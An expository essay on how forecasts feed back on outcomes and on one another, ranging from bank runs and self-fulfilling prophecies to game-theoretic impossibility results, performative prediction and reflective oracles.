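# Forecasters Who Predict One Another: How Mutual Prediction Can Reinforce Itself

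## How forecasts come to depend on other forecasts

A forecast loop occurs when forecasts affect the outcome they are about, or affect one another, and so affect later forecasts. Share prices, bank deposits and wars often depend on what people expect of them, whereas tomorrow's rain does not depend on what meteorologists expect. A predictor here is any person, program or institution whose forecasts others can react to or anticipate. Sociologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have studied what happens when many predictors face the same loop and each takes the others into account, and they disagree about the answer.

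Bank runs are the standard example. On Thursday, March 9, 2023, customers withdrew a quarter of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank, which served mainly technology firms and their investors. They were due to withdraw another 62% on Friday, but the bank closed first. Insurance covered only about 6% of its deposits, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Understanding the Speed and Size of Bank Runs in Historical Comparison* (2023), so nearly every large customer risked a loss by withdrawing late. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said that uninsured depositors saw the bank's own actions as a sign of distress and withdrew more than $40 billion that Thursday, as Fox Business reported in *Silicon Valley Bank*.

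Each of those customers had to forecast what the other customers would do as much as what would happen to the bank. Hardly any bank can pay out 87% of its deposits in two days, so someone who thought the bank sound but expected everyone else to leave had good reason to leave too, and leaving made that expectation a little more accurate. Technology explains only part of the speed. According to the St. Louis Fed essay, Continental Illinois lost 30% of its funding in ten days in 1984, in a run that already used wire transfers. The most unusual feature of the recent runs, according to the essay, was how closely connected or alike the depositors were. At Silicon Valley Bank, many shared the same venture capital backers and talked to one another during the run.

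A single forecaster can also change what they predict. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* discusses several such cases. A poor credit score raises the cost of borrowing and so makes default more likely. A program that marks a district as a crime hotspot brings in extra patrols, which record more crime. In a well-known school experiment from the 1960s, researchers told teachers that certain pupils, actually picked at random, were about to make rapid progress. Those pupils went on to gain more on an IQ test than their classmates. In each case the world responds to one forecast, so the forecaster mainly needs to know how strong that response will be. The bank's customers also needed to know what thousands of other people expected, which depended in turn on what those people thought everyone else would do.

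### Four kinds of link

The simplest link between predictors is an outcome that they all affect. In *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009) had groups of six people forecast a price for 50 periods. A formula set the actual price using the average of the six forecasts plus a little noise, so each person's forecast affected the price the other five were trying to predict. The participants had no direct contact. They saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not anyone else's, as del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) explain in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, which repeats the experiment with language models.

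Forecasters may also read one another's forecasts. Their forecasts can then influence one another even when they can't affect the outcome, as when people bet on an election without changing any votes. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulates such a betting market. Each trader's next estimate is a weighted average of the trader's own judgment and the current price, and the weight on the price measures how much the trader herds. Herding improves poor estimates while the price is accurate, but it makes good estimates worse once a very large trader has distorted the price. Traders who overcorrect may then make the price swing back and forth.

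AI systems have made this kind of link harder to see. People who look at others' predictions tend to make more similar predictions themselves, which can make the crowd less accurate. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes a new version of this problem, in which many people privately consult the same AI model, perhaps without knowing that they share a source. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten language-model agents took turns betting on 50 questions, each seeing the market price before it bet. The agents were all right or all wrong on the same question far more often than ten independent forecasters would have been. The paper attributes this similarity to preference optimization, a stage of training that fits models to preferences between answers. Agents trained alike could make the same errors without seeing one another's bets, so the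 visible price may not be the cause.

Forecasts can depend on one another even without a published forecast or visible price, if predictors model one another's reasoning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a theoretical work on learning agents, starts from the observation that an agent's neighbors form beliefs about it while it forms beliefs about them. An accurate model of the neighbors must therefore include their model of the agent. In that theory, the agent predicts its own actions along with everything else. An expectation about what others expect is called a higher-order expectation. John Maynard Keynes gave the famous illustration when he compared the stock market to a beauty contest in which the aim is to guess what average opinion will favor.

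Finally, predictors may act on what they expect the others to do, as the bank's customers did. Another case came in February 2026, when Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, published a story set in 2028 in which AI agents have replaced much white-collar work. Citrini said plainly that the story was not a prediction, but the Dow Jones index fell by more than 800 points the next day. DePorre (2026), in *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down*, called the story the primary reason for the fall, while Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) attributed the fall partly to the story. A trader who found the story far-fetched still had a reason to sell if other traders seemed likely to. We don't know how many traders reasoned this way, and explanations of a single day's trading should be treated with some caution.

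### The linear loop

The simplest model of a shared outcome is a straight line:

outcome = a + b × average forecast

The number a stands for everything that does not depend on the forecasts. The number b, the loop strength, is how far the outcome moves when the average forecast moves by one unit. For rain, b is zero. A higher forecast raises the outcome when b is positive (positive feedback) and lowers it when b is negative (negative feedback). Hommes (2013), in *Market Psychology, Animal Spirits and Reflexivity*, gives a standard example of each. Investors who expect a share to rise buy it, which pushes up its price. Farmers who expect a high price for pigs raise more of them, which lowers the price.

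A fixed point is a forecast that comes true once everyone has reacted to it. Setting the outcome equal to the forecast, F = a + bF, gives F = a/(1−b). In the experiment with six forecasters, b was 20/21 in one kind of market and −20/21 in the other, and the experimenters chose a so that the fixed point was 60 in both.

Whether forecasters reach the fixed point depends on how they revise their forecasts. Suppose everyone uses a crude rule and forecasts whatever the last outcome was. The three loops below all have a fixed point of 60 and start from a forecast of 70.

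| | b = 0.9, a = 6 | b = −0.5, a = 90 | b = −1.5, a = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First forecast | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| First outcome | 69 | 55 | 45 |
| Second outcome | 68.1 | 62.5 | 82.5 |
| Third outcome | 67.29 | 58.75 | 26.25 |
| Fourth outcome | 66.56 | 60.63 | 110.63 |

Each round multiplies the outcome's distance from 60 by b. When b is 0.9, the outcome falls slowly toward 60 and takes seven rounds to cover half the distance. When b is −0.5, it alternates between the two sides of 60, and its distance from 60 halves every round. When b is −1.5, it also alternates, but each jump is 50% larger than the last, so the outcome moves further and further from 60. The fixed point is still 60 in that case, because if everyone forecast 60, the outcome would be 60. But copying the last outcome leads there only when b is between −1 and 1.

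A good record in a strong positive loop is weak evidence that the forecasters know much about a, because their errors stay small even when their forecasts are far from the fixed point. A shared forecast misses the outcome by (1−b) times its distance from the fixed point. If people forecast 70 when the fixed point is 60, they miss by 1 at b = 0.9 and by 15 at b = −0.5. In the six-person experiment, participants earned up to 1,300 points a round, less as the square of their error grew, and nothing once they missed by seven or more. Leaving out the noise, a group that all forecast 70 under positive feedback would get a price of about 69.5 and earn about 1,294 points each. Under negative feedback, the price would be about 50.5 and all six would earn nothing.

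A forecaster who predicts the fixed point when others do not can even do worse than they do. If b = 0.9 and five of six forecasters predict 70 while the sixth, who has worked out the fixed point, predicts 60, the outcome is 67.5. The sixth misses by 7.5 and the others by only 2.5. Because the feedback is positive, the sixth would have done best by moving towards the others' mistaken forecast, to about 68.8. With negative feedback, an informed forecaster does better by staying away from the others' mistake. If b is −0.5 and the forecasts are the same, the outcome is about 55.8, so the five miss by more than 14 and the sixth by about 4.

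Loop strength also determines how far a lasting shock moves the fixed point. If *a* rises permanently from 6 to 7 and *b* is 0.9, the outcome first rises by one unit. Forecasters then raise their forecasts by one, which adds 0.9 to the next outcome. The increase after that is 0.81, and so on. The total effect is the shock times a multiplier of 1 + *b* + *b*² + … = 1/(1−*b*). Here the multiplier is 10, so the fixed point moves from 60 to 70. With *b* at −0.5, the same shock moves it by only two thirds of a unit. In the experiment's positive market, the multiplier was 21.

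A lasting mistake works much like a lasting shock. If everyone always forecasts one unit above the last outcome, the loop with b = 0.9 settles at an outcome of 69, which is nine units too high. The forecasters all predict 70, so they still see an error of one. Mistakes that differ from person to person do little harm because they mostly cancel in the average. The economist John Muth noted in 1961, in a passage that Hommes quotes, that this doesn't hold when the errors are strongly correlated. So it matters whether predictors read the same forecasts or had the same training, because either can correlate their errors.

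### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

Social scientists call the two-way dependence between a social situation and what people believe about it reflexivity, a word that the investor George Soros popularized in finance. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) gives an earlier account, which is also the best known. It describes an invented bank in 1932 that is solvent and well run but fails because a rumor of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that prompts behavior that makes the belief true. He contrasted this with astronomy, where predictions about Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. He also gave the example of two nations that each think war is inevitable and answer the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones, so that stockpiles grow and the expectation helps bring about the war. Merton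 complained that the false prophet can then cite events as proof of having been right from the start.

In a footnote, Robert Merton called the opposite of a self-fulfilling prophecy a "suicidal prophecy", a forecast that changes behavior in a way that makes it fail. A plainer term is "self-defeating forecast". Pig farmers' expectation of high prices is an example, because it can lead them to raise more pigs, which lowers prices.

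Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, tightened the definition by requiring that a different belief would have led to a different outcome, and that at least some of those involved mistakenly think their belief merely reflected the facts. Both conditions are hard to check from outside, because some banks fail when depositors panic and others fail because they are insolvent. The speed of the run on Silicon Valley Bank does not show whether the bank would have lasted without one. Biggs argues that driving on the left in Britain fails the second condition, since drivers know they keep left because others do. It is still a forecast that comes true because people hold it, so it is a fixed point in the sense used above, which requires neither an initially false belief nor a misunderstanding.

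Driving also shows that a loop can have more than one fixed point, since "everyone keeps right" would work equally well. A linear loop cannot have more than one unless b is exactly 1. When b is below 1, the effect of a false rumor gradually fades, as when a rumor of 70 produces 69 and then 68.1. A rumor can ruin a sound bank only if the loop is nonlinear. Suppose that all customers stay if they expect less than 30% of deposits to leave, and all run if they expect more. Then "nobody leaves" and "everybody leaves" both come true if people believe them, and a rumor can start a run by raising expected withdrawals above 30%. The strength of this loop is zero over most of the range and enormous at the threshold.

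Reversing the reaction removes the fixed points. Suppose that all the drivers in a town take the bridge when they hear that fewer than half will use it, and all avoid it otherwise. Everyone takes the bridge after a forecast of 40%, no one does after a forecast of 60%, and no number the traffic service could announce would come true.

Researchers disagree about how much trouble this makes for mutual prediction. Some argue that predictors who model one another logically cannot all be right. Others argue that a correct mutual forecast exists under fairly broad conditions and that predictors can learn it. Machine learning researchers, who use the term performative prediction when a forecast changes the data used to test it, emphasize the strength of the feedback. Still others think that forecasters enlarge one another's errors in practice, whatever the theory allows, or that rivals who predict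 each other end up in arms races. Part of the disagreement is factual, about whether better prediction of others stabilizes or destabilizes a feedback loop and how strong the loops in real markets and in technology are. Another question is whether designers can create a scoring rule that rewards an AI predictor for accuracy without rewarding it for making its forecasts come true.

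## The case that predictors cannot all predict one another

The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern gave an early and influential argument that mutual prediction defeats itself. In a 1928 book on economic forecasting, he dismissed the business-cycle curves of the Harvard Economic Service because he thought an economy was too complex to show regular patterns. He also wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure," an objection that would apply even to a simple economy. The historian Walter Friedman tells this story in *Fortune Tellers* (2014), and *Morgenstern Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019) reproduces the passage.

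Morgenstern took his illustration from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes is on a train from London to Dover, on his way to the Continent, and has seen his enemy Professor Moriarty at the station. He expects Moriarty to take a faster special train to Dover, so he gets off at an earlier stop, and the plan works. But a cleverer Moriarty would have foreseen this and gone to the earlier stop. If Holmes had foreseen that, he would have stayed on to Dover, and if Moriarty had foreseen that too, he would have gone to Dover as well. Moriarty wants to be at the same station as Holmes, who wants to avoid him. Whichever stations they choose, one of them would want to change on learning the other's choice, so they can't both predict correctly and both act on their predictions.

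Morgenstern returned to the chase in a 1935 article, quoted at length in Glasner's *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017). He argued that knowledge alone can never end the chain of guesses about guesses. Someone has to break it with an arbitrary decision, which the other person would then have to foresee as well. (Models of level-k reasoning assume that people simply stop after a certain number of steps, but a player who stops after two loses to one who takes three.) Morgenstern was criticizing economists' common assumption that people foresee the future perfectly in economic equilibrium, the state in which everyone's plans fit together. He replied that this would take "demi-gods", and that even they would end up like Holmes and Moriarty. He concluded that unlimited foresight and economic equilibrium were incompatible, and that adding more people made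 the problem worse.

The argument works for Holmes and Moriarty, but Morgenstern applied it too broadly. In 1937 Friedrich Hayek answered, on Glasner's reading, that correct foresight is part of the definition of equilibrium rather than a cause of it, because plans can only fit together if the expectations behind them are correct. Correct foresight is therefore impossible in a situation that has no equilibrium. Morgenstern had found one such situation, but he had not shown that economies in general are like it. Adding more people also doesn't always make correct prediction harder. In the town with the bridge, no forecast could come true because every driver reacted at the same threshold. If drivers instead differ in how much traffic they will put up with, so that the share taking the bridge falls steadily from 100% to zero as the forecast rises from zero to 100%, a forecast of 50% comes true.

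### Von Neumann's answer

The mathematician John von Neumann, who later wrote the founding book of game theory with Morgenstern, found that even two people can stop the chain by choosing at random. In the simplest example, matching pennies, two players each put down a coin, heads or tails up. The matcher wins a dollar from the other player if the coins agree and loses a dollar if they differ. If the matcher plays heads 60% of the time, an opponent who knows this can always play tails and gain 20 cents a round on average. If the matcher plays heads exactly half the time, the opponent averages zero whatever they do. When both play 50:50, each can know the other's strategy and still gain nothing by changing only their own. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium, and this is the only one in matching pennies.

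Von Neumann's minimax theorem, set out in Theorem of the Day's *Von Neumann's Minimax Theorem*, guarantees a solution like this for every two-player game with a finite list of moves in which one player's gain is the other's loss. In their 1944 book, von Neumann and Morgenstern applied it to the chase. They scored a capture at either station as 100 for Moriarty, an escape through Dover as −50, and Holmes getting off at Canterbury while Moriarty went on to Dover as zero. With these scores, Moriarty should go to Dover with a probability of 60% and Holmes with a probability of 40%, so they end up at the same station 48% of the time (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6). This is why von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that Holmes is "as good as 48% dead" when his train leaves London, a line quoted in Scientific American's *The Game Theory Hidden in the Mind of Sherlock Holmes*.

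So a correct mutual forecast does exist, but only of the odds. Moriarty can know exactly how Holmes decides and still go to the wrong station more often than not. Holmes's 40% is the one figure that leaves Moriarty indifferent between the stations, so to find it Holmes has to know what each outcome is worth to Moriarty. Moriarty would then do just as well with odds other than 60%, but those would give Holmes a reason to change his own. Glasner notes that the chase still has no equilibrium if it happens only once and neither man can randomize.

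### Learning from repeated play

Von Neumann's players know the game they are in and can calculate its solution. Most predictors have to learn about one another from experience, and the modern impossibility results concern whether they can. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that they sometimes can. In their model, each player starts with a belief about the other's strategy, updates it by Bayes' rule, and always chooses a best response, a strategy that does as well as possible given that belief. The players learn to predict each other if each belief gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. This condition, called a "grain of truth", is harder to guarantee than it seems, although Leike (2016) constructed a large class of strategies that contains a grain of truth in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

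No method of prediction works against every opponent. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) gives a short proof. Given any rule that produces a probability of heads before each round, an opponent can play heads whenever the rule gives heads 50% or less, and tails whenever it gives more. The rule's probability will then be off by at least 50 percentage points in every round. Players therefore have to limit the strategies they consider possible and hope that the other player's strategy is among them.

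A small example of Nachbar's shows how that hope can fail. Two people play matching pennies repeatedly, and each believes that the other is doing one of three things: always playing heads, always playing tails, or tossing a fair coin. If the other were doing one of these, a player would soon work out which. But none of the three is a best response to such a belief. The matcher does better by watching the other's first move and then copying it forever. This wins every later round against someone who always plays the same side, and on average it does as well as any other plan against a coin-tosser. Likewise, the other player does better by playing the opposite of the matcher's first move forever.

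Suppose both follow these plans and both open with heads. The matcher wins the first round and keeps playing heads, while the opponent switches to tails and stays there. After seeing heads and then tails, the matcher can only conclude that the opponent is flipping a coin. From then on the matcher expects heads half the time, sees tails every time and loses every round. With the other openings, too, whoever wins the first round loses all the later ones. A real player would soon get suspicious, but only by considering a strategy outside the original three.

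Adding more strategies does not solve the problem. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved that in a large class of games, the strategies that players consider possible cannot meet all of these conditions:

- Learnability: if both players use strategies from the set, each learns to predict the other.
- Consistency: the set contains a best response for each player.
- Caution and symmetry: if the set contains a strategy, it also contains trivial variants, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped, and what one player might do, the other might do too.

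The proof uses what Nachbar calls an "evil twin". In matching pennies, the evil twin of a fixed plan for the matcher is a plan for the opponent that plays the opposite side in every round. Suppose the set contains a fixed plan that is a best response for the matcher. By caution and symmetry, the set also contains its evil twin, so the matcher has to consider the twin possible. By learnability, a matcher who met the twin would come to predict it and see that the original plan was going to keep losing, so the plan can't have been a best response. Randomizing doesn't solve the problem, because a random strategy is a best response only if the fixed plans it mixes are too. A larger set just makes the best response more complicated, and once the set includes every possible strategy, nobody can learn to predict.

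In the published version of the earlier paper, Nachbar (1997) described the outcome as one in which each player chooses a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. Players can avoid this result by giving up caution. Two players who begin in a Nash equilibrium, each certain of the other's strategy, predict each other as well as anyone could. But they have to agree before the game begins, and how they come to agree is what a theory of learning needs to explain. In the 1996 version, Nachbar concluded only that theory cannot rule out failure, and he did not claim that failure is likely.

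### When players don't know each other's tastes

Nachbar's theorem depends on which strategies the players consider possible. *On the impossibility of predicting the behavior of rational agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) adds a little uncertainty about payoffs and proves a result that holds whatever the players believe at the start and however they learn.

In their version of matching pennies, the loser buys the winner an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a Coke or a bag of chips, depending on how the coins fell. The players meet once a day and their tastes never change, but neither knows how much the other likes each snack. Suppose for now that Ann, the matcher, and Bob, the other player, care only about today's round. If Ann's forecast of Bob makes tails even slightly better for her, she plays tails for certain. If Bob predicts this, he plays heads, which makes Ann's forecast wrong. So they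 can both predict well only if at least one of them randomizes.

A strictly rational player randomizes only when both options are exactly equally good. Suppose that ten days of play lead Bob to expect heads from Ann with a probability of 0.127. He is indifferent only if his tastes satisfy this equation:

0.127 × (buying a cone) + 0.873 × (eating chips) = 0.127 × (drinking a Coke) + 0.873 × (buying a shake)

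where each phrase in brackets stands for what that outcome is worth to him. If his tastes are random numbers from a continuous range, the chance that they fit the equation exactly is zero. A different history might have led him to a different forecast, but only finitely many histories are possible after ten days, so the chance that his tastes fit any of the resulting equations is still zero. The same goes for every other day, and for Ann. Neither of them ever randomizes, and every day at least one of them makes a bad forecast. A player is either predictable, and so open to exploitation, or badly predicted.

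Even a slight preference has this effect. Suppose that Bob gains 1 from winning with heads and 1.1 from winning with tails, and loses 1 when Ann wins. He is indifferent only if he thinks Ann will play heads with a probability of 20/41, or about 48.8%. If he expects 48%, he plays heads for certain, and if he expects 49%, he plays tails for certain. Like the depositors with their 30% threshold, he changes his choice only at a single point. Ann doesn't know his preferences, so she doesn't know where that point is.

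James Jordan used this kind of argument in 1993 for players who ignore the future. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. That case is much harder because patient players might find complicated strategies that are predictable without randomizing. Their theorem covers two-player games of pure conflict in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize among all their moves. Each payoff changes randomly once, before play begins, and the players then learn only from each other's moves. If the range of the changes is small enough, then with probability one some player never learns to predict, meaning that the average squared error of that player's probability forecasts does not shrink to zero. Play does not settle near a Nash equilibrium either. Young later restated the result as an "uncertainty principle" for strategic interactions in *The possible and the impossible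 in multi agent learning*.

Foster and Young also extended the result to any finite game, provided that the changes to payoffs follow a normal distribution. The extension guarantees only that failure has some positive probability. Normally distributed changes can be any size, so they can by chance turn even a very different game into something like matching pennies, but the probability of that may be tiny.

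The main theorem also assumes that players respond to arbitrarily small differences in payoff. If people make small random errors, and choose a slightly better option only slightly more often, Bob shifts gradually between options instead of jumping from one to the other. Norman (2022) notes in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that a learning rule of this sort, called stochastic fictitious play, reaches an approximate equilibrium in repeated matching pennies. Even when the players fail to predict each other, a spectator may predict quite well. In ordinary fictitious play, each player responds to how often the other has played heads so far. Neither needs to randomize, yet over the long run each plays heads about as often as the equilibrium requires. Someone forecasting a market price or a bank's total withdrawals may need only that kind of average.

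### Games in which both players want to agree

Two drivers choosing a side of the road have no reason to outwit each other, so Foster and Young's main theorem does not apply. Nachbar's theorem, however, covers many games like this. It holds for any game in which randomizing guarantees each player more, on average, than any fixed move does. Besides matching pennies, that includes many coordination games, in which players gain by fitting their moves to each other's. It does not cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because one move is best in each round whatever the other player does.

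Norman argues that coordination games fall under the theorem only because Nachbar's version of learnability demands too much. The evil twin profits from thwarting its victim in matching pennies, but in a coordination game it also hurts itself, since both players lose when they fail to coordinate. Norman therefore requires only that players can learn to predict play that is close to optimal for both of them, given their beliefs. Under this condition, cautious players can learn to coordinate. However, his proof for games in which both players gain by choosing the same action assumes that they know a limit on how many past rounds the other's strategy depends on, which is a demanding assumption for strangers. Matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors remain a problem even under this weaker condition, at least for players who are not too patient.

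Bank runs are more like driving than like the chase between Holmes and Moriarty. The impossibility results do not rule out thousands of depositors all correctly predicting a run. Speculators who each hope to sell just before the others are more like Holmes and Moriarty, because each gains only if the rest guess wrong.

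## The case that a correct mutual forecast exists and can be learned

Morgenstern thought a widely accepted forecast would cause reactions that made it fail. Two papers published in 1954 argued that a forecaster can allow for those reactions in advance. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events*, considered the price of a commodity whose suppliers respond to a published price forecast, and Herbert Simon considered election polls. Both papers used the same mathematics to show that, under fairly mild conditions, at least one forecast comes true after everyone has read it and reacted.

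Suppose a candidate wins a share of 0.55 + 0.2(p − 0.5) of the vote when a pollster publishes a forecast of p. A forecast of 50% leads to a vote of 55%, and each further point in the forecast adds a fifth of a point to the vote, because a few voters like to back the winner. If the pollster publishes 55%, the candidate gets 56%, and if the pollster then raises the forecast to 56%, the candidate gets 56.2%. Setting the vote equal to the forecast gives p = 0.45/0.8 = 0.5625, so a forecast of 56.25% comes exactly true. This is a linear loop with b = 0.2. If voters rallied to the weaker side instead, with b = −0.2, the correct forecast would be about 54.2%. Social scientists call these the bandwagon and underdog effects. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ on how strong they are.

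The argument also works if the line relating the vote to the forecast is curved, as long as it has no breaks. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting vote up the side, the forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal. The vote can't fall below 0% or exceed 100%, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and must meet it somewhere. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both papers used, extends this to several quantities at once, such as the vote shares of five parties. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of social forecasting are the ones a forecaster would face even without publishing anything.

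Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that forecasters can find the right figure only if they know fully how people will react to a forecast, including how far they will believe it. If only half as many voters respond to the poll, b falls to 0.1 and the forecast that comes true is 55.6%, so a pollster who published 56.25% would miss by about 0.6 points. Palacio-Vera also describes Rothschild's 1964 model of a farm market, in which a perfect public forecast let the price settle through smaller and smaller swings, while an imperfect one kept it from ever reaching equilibrium.

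Palacio-Vera's own model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how many people believe it. If everyone is a tracker and trusts the forecaster, a public forecast can come true even if the forecaster doesn't know what people would have done without it.

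### When the reaction jumps

The proof fails if the curve has a break in it. Suppose the candidate gets 55% of the vote after any forecast of 50% or less, and 45% after any higher forecast, perhaps because supporters stay at home once they think the race is won. The only possible results are 55% and 45%, but forecasting either one produces the other, so no published forecast can come true, as in the town with the bridge.

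The mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon had no right to assume continuity, because votes come in whole numbers. In a large electorate this matters less than it seems. If raising the forecast by one vote never changes how more than a few people vote, some forecast will come within a few votes of the result. The objection is serious when many people switch at the same point, but then the shared threshold causes the problem rather than the whole numbers.

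A different limit appears when the forecast depends on data about the economy. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, took up Grunberg and Modigliani's question for a whole economy of people trading under uncertainty. Jordan required only that the forecast be statistically correct. Even such a forecast may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless it uses a very narrow class of data, and forecasters usually want to use all the data they can get.

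Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves a more optimistic result without assuming continuity. However people react to forecasts, an accurate forecaster exists and a program can find one efficiently. A forecaster counts as accurate here if it passes every test in a chosen set. Each test c gives every case a weight that depends on the facts of the case and on the forecast, and the forecaster passes if the average of c × (outcome − forecast) is close to zero. One test might count only young patients, and another might give extra weight to high forecasts. If the only test weights all cases equally, the average forecast has to roughly match the average outcome, which Perdomo identifies as the standard used in 1954.

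The forecaster may have to randomize to meet this standard. In the election with the jump, suppose the pollster tosses a coin to decide whether to publish 50% or 50.1%. The candidate gets 55% of the vote after a forecast of 50%, and 45% after a forecast of 50.1%. Over many elections, the average vote is 50% and the average forecast is 50.05%. Each forecast misses by about five points, but a test that gives nearly the same weight to 50% and 50.1% cannot detect this, because the errors almost cancel. Anyone who sorted the elections by the exact forecast would see the errors.

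A program can find such forecasts without knowing how people react. One method that Perdomo uses, called K29, keeps a running total of past errors and can give more weight to errors on similar cases and forecasts. The total is positive around forecasts that have been too low and negative around forecasts that have been too high. The program forecasts the value at which the total is zero, or an extreme value if no value makes it zero. In the jumping election, forecasts up to 50% turn out too low and forecasts above 50% too high, so the program's forecasts end up close to 50%. After n cases, the finished forecaster picks at random one of the n rules that the program used. The guaranteed limit on its error shrinks with the square root of n, so halving that limit takes four times as many cases. That is also the usual rate in machine learning when forecasts don't affect the outcome.

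This is compatible with Nachbar's example of an opponent who defeats any prediction rule. If a program's forecasts hover around 50% against that opponent, heads will come up about half the time, so the forecasts are accurate on average even though they miss badly in every round. A player who bet on them could still lose every time. Perdomo's guarantee therefore suits a hospital that forecasts the health of thousands of patients better than a player with one opponent or a pollster with one election. The finished forecaster also depends on people's reaction staying the same. The running version works for any sequence of outcomes, including one produced by other forecasters who are also learning, but its forecasts are accurate only on average.

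Perdomo also shows that accurate forecasts of this kind can be useless. Suppose that an event's probability is always one percentage point above the forecast when the forecast is 50% or less, and one point below it otherwise. An accurate forecaster mixes forecasts of 50% with forecasts just above it. The event then happens half the time, and the forecasts don't help predict when. Their average squared error is about 0.25, as bad as any forecast could do here. A forecaster who always announced 0% would be slightly wrong, since the event would happen 1% of the time, but the average squared error would be only 0.01. Perdomo concludes that a good forecaster has to steer the outcome as well as match it, which here means pushing it to an extreme where it is easy to predict.

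### Why a grain of truth is hard to find

Perdomo's forecaster only has to track how people react, whereas players in a repeated game try to work out each other's strategies. Kalai and Lehrer proved that they will succeed if each begins with a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives the other's actual strategy some probability above zero. Suppose that Ann gives Bob's actual strategy a probability of one in a thousand. Her overall forecast is a weighted average of what all the strategies on her list predict, so she gives any sequence of moves, however long, at least a thousandth of the probability that Bob's strategy gives it. If she gave even odds on ten moves that were in fact certain, her probability for that sequence would be 1,024 times too low, which is more than this limit allows, so she can make only a finite number of serious mistakes.

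If Ann and Bob both have a grain of truth and both choose best responses to their beliefs, their play eventually comes arbitrarily close to the play of an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain more than a tiny amount by changing strategy. They need to see each other's moves but don't need to know each other's payoffs.

The hard part is finding a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player in a repeated version believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best response is to cooperate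 until the other seems likely to defect soon, and then to defect first. This strategy is also in the set that both players consider, so each player's beliefs contain a grain of truth. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the other's last move, the best response is no longer in the set.

Adding the missing strategy does not help for long. If Bob adds Ann's best response to his list, his beliefs change, and his own best response may change too. Ann then has to add Bob's new strategy, which may change her best response again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls this circle the core of the grain-of-truth problem when several agents interact. Starting with every possible strategy also fails, because there are too many for each to get a positive probability. Limiting the list to strategies that a computer could carry out doesn't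 work either, because the best response to a belief covering all of those is generally one that no computer could carry out. And if each player runs the other's program to predict it, the first program runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever finishes.

### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues solved the problem with an imaginary device, the reflective oracle, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano had introduced in 2015. A program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability greater than a given number. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is higher than that number and no if it is lower. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

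That last rule prevents contradictions. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always output 1, so either answer would be false. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer at random. This works for the same reason that coin tosses solved matching pennies and the jumping election. When a reaction jumps across the diagonal, a random mixture of the two sides can land on it.

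Players can use the oracle to choose their moves. In matching pennies, Ann writes a program that outputs 1 with a probability above one half if heads is worth more to her than tails, and below one half if it is worth less. She then asks the oracle whether that probability is above one half. If one side is better, the answer identifies it. If they are equally good, the oracle picks one for her at random, with odds that make the players' beliefs about one another consistent, so she doesn't need a reason to randomize.

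The strategies that programs can carry out with the oracle's help include every ordinary computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about the whole set. A player who best-responds to such beliefs is therefore also using a strategy in the set. Leike and colleagues concentrated on players who don't know what game they are in. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, repaired gaps in the earlier argument and proved the result for the case that Kalai and Lehrer had studied, a known game played repeatedly. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round end up choosing heads or tails at random, with about equal probability.

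Wyeth and colleagues explain why this doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems. Nachbar's proof works only if the set contains fixed plans that the random strategies could turn out to follow, because each of those plans has an evil twin. With a reflective oracle, the set contains some random strategies without any of the fixed plans they could turn out to follow. Those plans exist as endless lists of moves, but no program in the set produces them, so players don't have to consider the plans' evil twins.

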